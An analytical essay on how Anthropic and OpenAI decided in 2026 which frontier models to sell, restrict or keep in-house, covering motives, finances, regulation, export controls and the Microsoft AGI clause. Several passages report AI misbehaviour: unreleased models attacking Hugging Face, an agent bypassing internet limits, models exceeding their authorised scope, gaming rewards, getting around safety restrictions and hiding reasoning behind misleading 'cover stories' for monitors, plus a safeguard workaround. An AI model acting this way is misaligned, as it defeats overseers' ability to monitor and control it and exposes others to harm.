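In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their strongest models to the public, offered others only to selected customers, and kept others for their own staff. None of these models was a general superintelligence, since even the unreleased ones had not surpassed people in virtually every field by late November, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The year's decisions therefore show how developers behave before they reach superintelligence, and their incentives may change again if one of them does.

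### What each motive predicts

Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives, but they can compare its behaviour with what each motive would lead them to expect.

| Main motive | What the developer would do | What would be surprising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling access | Release models quickly and cut prices when rivals catch up | Holding back a finished model that customers would pay for |
| Using the model for AI research | Keep even safe models in-house for months, and sell weaker ones to pay the bills | Stopping its own staff from using the model |
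| Entering other industries | Withdraw access from customers it competes with, and sell finished products instead | Selling its best model to those competitors on equal terms |
| Avoiding danger | Restrict a release at first and widen it as safeguards improve | Widening access because a rival has caught up, with no better safeguards |

A restricted release fits every motive except selling access, because it keeps a model away from criminals, rivals who might distil it, and customers the developer hopes to replace. The right-hand column is therefore more useful for telling the motives apart. A company can also have several motives at once and may act on a different one for each model.

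### Anthropic sells two versions of one model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. It later released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Its June system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) covered Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

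Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in the autumn. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November; according to Observer, they are variants of the same model. Organisations can use the Mythos version only after Anthropic has vetted them through its programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* notes that these were Anthropic's first frontier models since Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The company said that both had passed rigorous safety tests, and that it had built new tools to evaluate them and monitor them after release.

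The arrangement is close to what the danger motive predicts. Anthropic restricts the version that could do the most harm and admits customers based on who they are and what work they do. A company that only wanted to charge more for the better version would admit anyone willing to pay.

The research motive explains the arrangement less well. Fable 5.2 is a variant of the same model, so a rival can buy its outputs and distil much of what Anthropic knows how to build. Withholding Mythos 5.2 would protect Anthropic's lead only if the restricted abilities were also the ones that matter for AI research.

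Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the chip shortage it describes in its prospectus. Suppose a chip earns $6 an hour running an older model and would earn $5 an hour running Mythos Preview at a price most customers would accept. While customers are still queuing for the older model, Anthropic would lose $1 an hour on each chip it moved to Mythos Preview. It would earn more by selling Mythos Preview only to the few organisations that value it most, even if the model were perfectly safe.

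A chip shortage doesn't explain the November models as well. Two variants of one model should cost about the same to run, so a shortage would give Anthropic no reason to sell one to everybody and the other only to vetted customers.

The November release also fits a commercial motive. Anthropic launched the models the day before it gave investors a price range for its shares, so it had a strong reason to have something new on sale by then. It also advertised them as cheaper and faster to run, as a seller under pressure from cheaper rivals would.

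### OpenAI restricts one Astra and shelves the next

OpenAI decided how to release GPT-6 Astra shortly after its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its safety framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in training the company's latest models for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

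On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, although OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen some restrictions.

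The pause in internal work is the best evidence that OpenAI was worried about danger, because a developer that held Astra back to use it for research would not have stopped any of its staff from using it. But the pause covered only work that did not meet the new controls, and the model was on its way to customers less than four weeks later.

The release itself makes commercial sense, because OpenAI removed a narrow set of abilities that most customers don't need and sold the rest. Suppose Astra could bring in $10 billion a year, of which 2%, or $200 million, would come from customers who want its strongest cyber functions. If selling those functions freely carried a 5% chance of an attack that would cost OpenAI $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, the expected loss would be $250 million. That is more than the functions would bring in, so a company that cared only about profit would also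 restrict them.

In late September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI had announced another pause that month, after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which presumably included GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that can't use tools can't run experiments, so the company was giving up much of the model's value for research as well as its value to customers. Selling only the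 cheaper model would make sense if OpenAI wanted the stronger one for research, but the pause counts against that explanation.

Developers also have a commercial reason to shelve such a model. If a company asks an AI agent to tidy a database, it doesn't want the agent to explore the rest of the network. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and OpenAI would have had trouble selling one to careful customers.

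OpenAI seems to have gone only a short time without a top model on sale. By mid-November, Zvi was including GPT-6.2 Astra in his comparison of recent models and rated it level with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI was willing to lose some weeks of sales, but there is no sign that it gave up selling its best models.

### Evidence that would separate safety from profit

Safety and commercial reasons often lead a developer to the same decision, because a dangerous model can also hurt the company that sells it. The company may face lawsuits, lose customers or have its technology stolen long before anyone's survival is at stake. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors it could be sued over harm its models cause.

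A restricted release is, by itself, only weak evidence of the developer's motive. For example, suppose an observer thinks that danger and commercial advantage are equally likely to be a developer's main reason for restricting models. The observer also thinks the developer would restrict a particular model 90% of the time if its main concern were danger, and 60% of the time if it were commercial advantage. Seeing the restriction then raises the probability that danger is the main reason from 50% to only 60%.

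If the developer also stops its own staff from using the model, the probability that it is worried about danger rises to about 94%. This assumes it would stop them 40% of the time if it were worried about danger, but only 4% of the time if it wanted an advantage. Those percentages are invented, and the calculation also assumes that neither restriction makes the other more likely once the motive is known. But the example shows why OpenAI's pauses in internal use are better evidence of worry about danger than its limits on what customers can do.

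The timing of wider access would also help show whether competition or safety was the reason for it. If OpenAI opened Astra's cyber functions to more customers a week after a rival began selling similar ones, competition would be the more likely reason. Safety would be more likely if OpenAI did so after outside testers had failed to break a new safeguard and no rival had begun selling similar functions.

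The details of a restriction can also point to its motive. A developer that feared distillation would limit how much text any customer could buy, whatever the subject, and would exclude other AI companies first. One that feared cyberattacks would have no reason to limit a law firm checking contracts. Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity and biomedical work and OpenAI's refusals of cyber requests both target particular dangers, which slightly favours the safety explanation.

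The most persuasive evidence would be a restriction that loses the developer a lot of money and protects nothing it could sell. Anthropic's best candidate is a delay in training. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, and *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the delay lasted more than a month. A company spokesperson confirmed to Mills that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training to allow for more security. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

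Even this delay could benefit Anthropic commercially. Better security makes the model, which would be one of the company's most valuable assets, harder to steal. Customers also wanted more computing than Anthropic had, so the company could have rented them some of the chips that the training run would have used. The delay was still costly, because it held up every later step in building and selling the model.

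### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of the cost. More than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. The first version left out the full results for that quarter, but Anthropic added them on 2 November. The table uses figures from the amended prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

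| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

New models therefore brought in at least $13.6 billion in three months. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models at the start of April, by the end of September it would have kept only the part of that revenue that came from customers content with older models.

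Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean that selling access had become unprofitable.

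The short-term rental is more revealing, because a company that pays a premium for extra chips must think they are worth at least that much, either for serving customers or for research. Anthropic expects to rent even more computing this way in the near term. But its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell slightly, from about $1.82 in the first half of the year to $1.71 in the third quarter. That could be because chips had become more expensive or because Anthropic was using more of them for research.

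Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly again by October. The company put its annual rate of revenue at about $81 billion at the end of that month, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita. If growth continued at that pace and came entirely from new models, delaying every release by a month would lower revenue by about $830 million in each month that followed, or $5 billion over six months. The real loss would be smaller, because some of the growth comes from customers finding more uses for models they already have, but it might easily exceed a billion dollars.

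Anthropic's spending commitments leave it limited room for such losses. It disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments on 2 November and expects to incur about $447.5 billion of that before December 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its annualized revenue in October. The latest total, from 10 November, is $900.9 billion. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that these totals exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements that don't specify a fixed amount.

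The share sale reduced the immediate pressure. Anthropic expected to receive about $84.6 billion from the offering and a related private sale, if its shares sold in the middle of the price range. Added to the $131 billion it had in June, that would cover the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 about three times, before counting its other costs. A company with that much cash can afford to hold back one model for a few months, but it can't meet its commitments if it holds back every new model for several years.

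Ordinary shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic release a model. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Hanson's point about controlling shareholders applies here because the founders can consider outcomes that an ordinary investor would ignore.

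The founders' control protects them from being outvoted, but they still need investors, and shareholders can sell. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites a report that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on 24 November, less than a week after trading was due to begin. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and makes its shares less useful for attracting staff.

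TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic warns investors its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic will accept large losses for safety, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zvi infers from the same prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

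### Research and products at Anthropic

The prospectus supports one half of the research prediction, since Anthropic's staff are clearly using Claude heavily for their own work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, up from just over 80% in the spring. Anthropic also warns that AI may soon speed up its progress sharply.

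The other half of the prediction is that a developer will stop selling the models that help it most. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, which is hard to reconcile with that. The company could be selling its second-best models while using better ones internally, but so far it has been able to do both research and sales by renting more computing.

Faster research may also make each release harder to check. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. If so, the desire to speed up research and the concern about danger would both lead developers to use models internally for longer. If a model stayed in the laboratory for six months, outsiders would not know whether staff were testing it or using it to train the next one.

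The evidence on whether developers are entering other industries is mixed. In the third quarter, more than half of the Anthropic customers that spent at least $100,000 in a year used at least one of Anthropic's own applications alongside its platform for building software, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Anthropic is therefore selling more finished products to companies that might otherwise have built them or bought them elsewhere. But these customers still use the platform, so the applications are adding to sales of platform access rather than replacing them.

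### Mathematics from models that nobody can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown the public what their unreleased models can do in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

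Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof is very reliable as long as the Lean version states the same theorem as the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Other mathematicians have to check any proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they accept it, and checking a long proof of a famous problem can take months or years.

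It matters more here that developers have these models and use them than that the proofs are correct. Even if the Riemann proof turned out to be wrong, Anthropic would still have a research model that customers can't buy. This fits the motive of keeping a model for the developer's own research, but the developer could also be withholding it because release would be dangerous. A model can be safe to use on a proof, because a mathematician checks the output before anything is done with it, and still be unsafe to connect to customers' computers.

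Publishing the results fits poorly with the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo predicted, because a developer that wanted to hide its lead would not publish hundreds of manuscripts from its best model. Publishing makes sense for a developer seeking investors, staff or future customers, since the proofs show what the model can do without letting a rival distil it. A few hundred finished proofs are much less useful for training a competing model than unlimited answers to questions the competitor chooses.

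### The dispute over future models

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources described debates at both companies, and among other AI researchers, about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the safety problems were fixable.

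The sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the ones on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. They gave two reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

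If these accounts are accurate, they create a problem for gradual release. A developer that plans to widen access as its safeguards improve needs to test whether they work. When a model can recognise the test and disguise its reasoning, passing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A cautious developer might then have to keep the model restricted indefinitely, even after fixing every known fault.

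An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Axios reported, neither company denied that the debates took place.

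The article is good evidence that some employees are worried, but not of how many. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and some of the sources didn't work at either company. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees who own shares stand to lose money if their warnings delay a release, which makes the warnings somewhat more credible. There is also evidence outside the article that unreleased models can be hard to control, most obviously the attack on Hugging Face.

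In the interviews by Field and colleagues a year earlier, researchers who expected developers to keep their best models to themselves mostly mentioned competitors and limited computing power, while Mills's sources are worried about losing control. Both groups describe the same outcome, but developers who keep a model because it helps them compete will use it as much as they can, whereas heavy use for research makes little sense if they keep it because they can't control it, as Anthropic's reply suggests.

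Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and let customers use them only through products for business, science or mathematics. It could prevent a good deal of misuse, since a product that designs proteins needn't answer questions about breaking into computers. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks even in testing and using the models internally.

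Big Technology recommends the same arrangement to a developer that has a narrow lead and wants to maximise profit. A company could adopt it purely for safety and then find that the products earn more than selling access did. Better safeguards would remove the original reason for keeping the model in-house, but by then the company would have a commercial reason not to release it.

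## How laws, governments and contracts change the choice

A law can lead a developer to keep a model in-house even when releasing it would otherwise pay better. Suppose releasing a model is worth $5 billion to its developer, and using the same chips for research is worth $4.5 billion. If a law requires a month of safety tests before release, and the delay costs the developer $1 billion, release is worth $4 billion and the developer does better to keep the model in-house. If the law also requires the tests before internal use, at the same cost, research is worth $3.5 billion and release is the better choice.

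The second rule works only if regulators can enforce it inside the company. Outsiders can see which models a developer sells, but usually not which ones its staff are running.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code and training data on request, and ban them from deploying a model unless they comply. But it counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a developer could run a very capable model internally for years without the government finding out.

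### Three sets of rules for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to large developers of frontier models. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but also impose separate duties for internal use. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and a Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it should comply. The table is based on Kwon and Casper's analysis.

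| | Main duties for internal use | Trigger | What remains uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; send the state a confidential summary every quarter; report critical incidents within 15 days | Being a large frontier developer; the developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house | No definition of "extensively"; no register of developers; no independent check of the summaries |
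| RAISE Act | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | Similar, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No definition of "extensively"; no whistleblower protection; no independent check of the summaries |
| EU rules | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life; report serious incidents | Putting a system into service, including for the company's "own use" | Developers judge which changes require a new assessment; regulators may get only a general description of safety procedures |

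California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both state laws still give developers more privacy if they don't release a model. A developer has to publish a report about a new model before selling it, but the state keeps summaries about internal use confidential. California's legislators had planned to make the internal assessments public too, but dropped the idea when they amended the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A developer that wants to hide its progress from rivals therefore has a small extra reason not to sell.

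The legal costs are tiny. The same amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A rule that delayed a release by a month would matter far more.

The rules also fit internal models badly because those models can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report. Developers also often use internal versions that comply with any request, so the models that outsiders see least may have the fewest safeguards.

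The EU's rules are the hardest to interpret. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. They also cite a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act covers most models that staff use for real work.

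Yet Kwon and Casper also say that regulators won't receive detailed reports on internal models, because developers owe those reports only when they place a model on the market. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the recital means an internal model is legally on the market, the developer should owe the detailed report too. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer can reasonably expect to disclose less about a model it uses only internally.

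### Disclosing more about internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on models that do what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, safety testing and maintaining the developer's core systems. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of the models changed significantly. Developers would publish a general version and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

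If developers can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review?

Under this proposal, a developer would have to report a model because of the work it does. The developer couldn't avoid reporting by withholding the model from customers, and selling it wouldn't add any reporting duty.

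The best argument for the proposal is that outside scrutiny finds real faults. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, so developers can share such information without publishing it. Reports on internal models would also make it easier to tell how far ahead a developer really is.

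However, that information could make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer shows it has moved a lot of computing to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Anthropic has already disclosed that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, so competitors know roughly what they would gain from a similar model. Confidential reports would reduce this problem, but the public would learn less.

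Outsiders may also be unable to check the reports. They can discover a false report only if they eventually get access to the model or an employee speaks up, and by then the developer may have gained what it wanted. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead regulators because a written record could later expose them, but this seems too optimistic about a developer with a very valuable lead. Reporting duties are therefore a good start, but they need inspections to back them up.

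### A duty to sell what the developer uses

Cotra's proposal goes further and would make developers sell any model they use internally. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, she adds that a third party would have to verify compliance.

A duty to sell would remove the research advantage of keeping a model secret, since rivals could use the model for their own research at the same time. Customers could also defend themselves with the same AI the developer has. Cotra considers preventing a monopoly by keeping several companies at the same level instead, but she thinks a closer race would leave less time for safety work. A duty to sell partly shares this problem, because it gives trailing developers a better model to learn from.

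It works much less well for a model that is dangerous to sell. Suppose a model is extremely good at breaking into computers. Using it for research is worth $20 billion to the developer, and selling access would bring in another $10 billion. Criminals would use the model to cause $200 billion in damage, and the courts would make the developer pay $25 billion for it.

Without the rule, the developer keeps the model in-house and gains $20 billion. Under the rule, it can either sell the model and gain

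20 + 10 − 25 = $5 billion,

or shelve it and gain nothing. It should sell, leaving other people to bear $175 billion in losses. If the courts made it pay $35 billion instead, selling would lose it $5 billion and it would shelve the model. The duty to sell would then work as a ban on internal use. That would still prevent the concentration of power that Cotra fears, but it would also prevent safety researchers from studying the model before it was safe enough to sell.

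Lawmakers could exempt safety research from a duty to sell models, but they would then have to separate it from research that makes the next model stronger, and the same experiment can do both. They would also have to decide what counts as the same model. If selling Claude Fable 5 counted as selling the less restricted Mythos 5, a developer could sell a version that refused to help with AI research and keep one that helps for its own use. The duty would also achieve little without some limit on price, because a developer could charge more than anyone would pay.

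A narrower rule might require developers to sell to vetted buyers, including some competitors and government agencies. This would prevent exclusive use without giving every criminal access, but somebody would have to choose the buyers, as the US government did for a few days in June 2026.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 June, his administration used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

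Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions on these two models the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. It kept selling its weaker models.

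The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

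By 27 June the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and customers regained access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* does not present the commitments as a change in the law.

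The government let the model with fewer safeguards return first because only a small group of approved organisations would use it. That same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Both decisions made restricted release safer for a developer than selling to everyone.

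Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, so keeping the models in-house would not have fully protected the company. A developer that relies on foreign researchers could lose a lot of its research capacity under such an order, even if it had never sold the model.

The episode also gives developers a reason to say less about their models' dangers, because frank warnings could lose them sales. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting its models as dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a formal review process instead of case-by-case decisions. A predictable process would let them plan releases, though it wouldn't necessarily make approval easier to get.

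### When a government is likely to intervene

A government has little reason to seize a model that does ordinary office work, but a very strong reason to control one that could defeat its army. Government intervention should therefore become more likely as models improve, whether the developer sells the model openly or uses it in secret.

The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare these with a restricted release that the government has approved. It assumes that an option is worth nothing if the government stops it.

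| | Value if left alone | Chance the government stops it | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Human-level AI** | | | |
| Open sale | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| Secret internal use | 60 | 5% | 57 |
| Approved release | 70 | 1% | 69 |
| **Superintelligence** | | | |
| Open sale | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Secret internal use | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| Approved release | 300 | 10% | 270 |

With human-level AI, open sale is the developer's best choice whether or not it considers the risk of government intervention. With superintelligence, secrecy would be best if nobody interfered, but the risk of intervention makes approved release the best choice. Secrecy is better only if the chance that the government stops it is below 46%.

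That chance depends largely on whether the government finds out. SB 53 makes discovery more likely by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks, though automation makes it less likely. If a developer told the White House in confidence, as Kokotajlo expects, it might gain some of the protection of approval.

A developer that depends on the government's approval may have to accept uses it would otherwise refuse. Kahn writes that in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing their use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models for government contracts.

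### A contract with a threshold for AGI

Private contracts can change the payoffs too. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement gave it rights only to OpenAI's technology from before AGI. According to wording quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover that system.

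The original terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI has paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue; *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives this figure for the later terms and describes it as unchanged. If an AGI system had brought in $50 billion a year, exempting those sales would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year. OpenAI would also have kept full control of the technology. But it still needed Microsoft's money and computing, so a declaration that Microsoft thought premature could have hurt OpenAI badly. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

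A 2023 agreement reportedly made the test for AGI financial. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. OpenAI would have struggled to prove this with a model that had never earned anything. The new test therefore gave OpenAI a reason to sell a powerful model before declaring AGI, and less reason to declare AGI for a model that only its staff used.

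In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, but the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. OpenAI therefore still had good reason to seek verification, but it could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI.

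A less noticed term of the agreement gave OpenAI a reason to keep an AGI model in-house. If OpenAI sold the model, Microsoft would keep its rights to it through 2032. But the agreement classed models intended only for internal use as research, and Microsoft's rights to research would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights to an internal model sooner by having the panel verify AGI. It would have to show the panel the model, so it couldn't keep the model completely secret.

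Under the terms in force since 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Declaring AGI no longer reduces what OpenAI owes, so OpenAI has no financial reason to declare it early or to rush a system to market to pass a profit test.

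OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft still slightly favours internal use, because OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of what customers spend but nothing for using its own model. In the earlier illustration with 100 units of computing, a 20% share lowers the developer's income per unit sold from 3 to 2.4, which raises the best amount of computing for research from 47 units to 63. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, it keeps the full 3 again and should move those 16 units back to customers.

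The AGI clause no longer affects the payments, but it may still affect Microsoft's rights to research. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect, although the April announcement doesn't mention those rights or the expert panel. If the rights still end when the panel verifies AGI, OpenAI has a reason to seek a declaration of AGI even for a model it never intends to sell.
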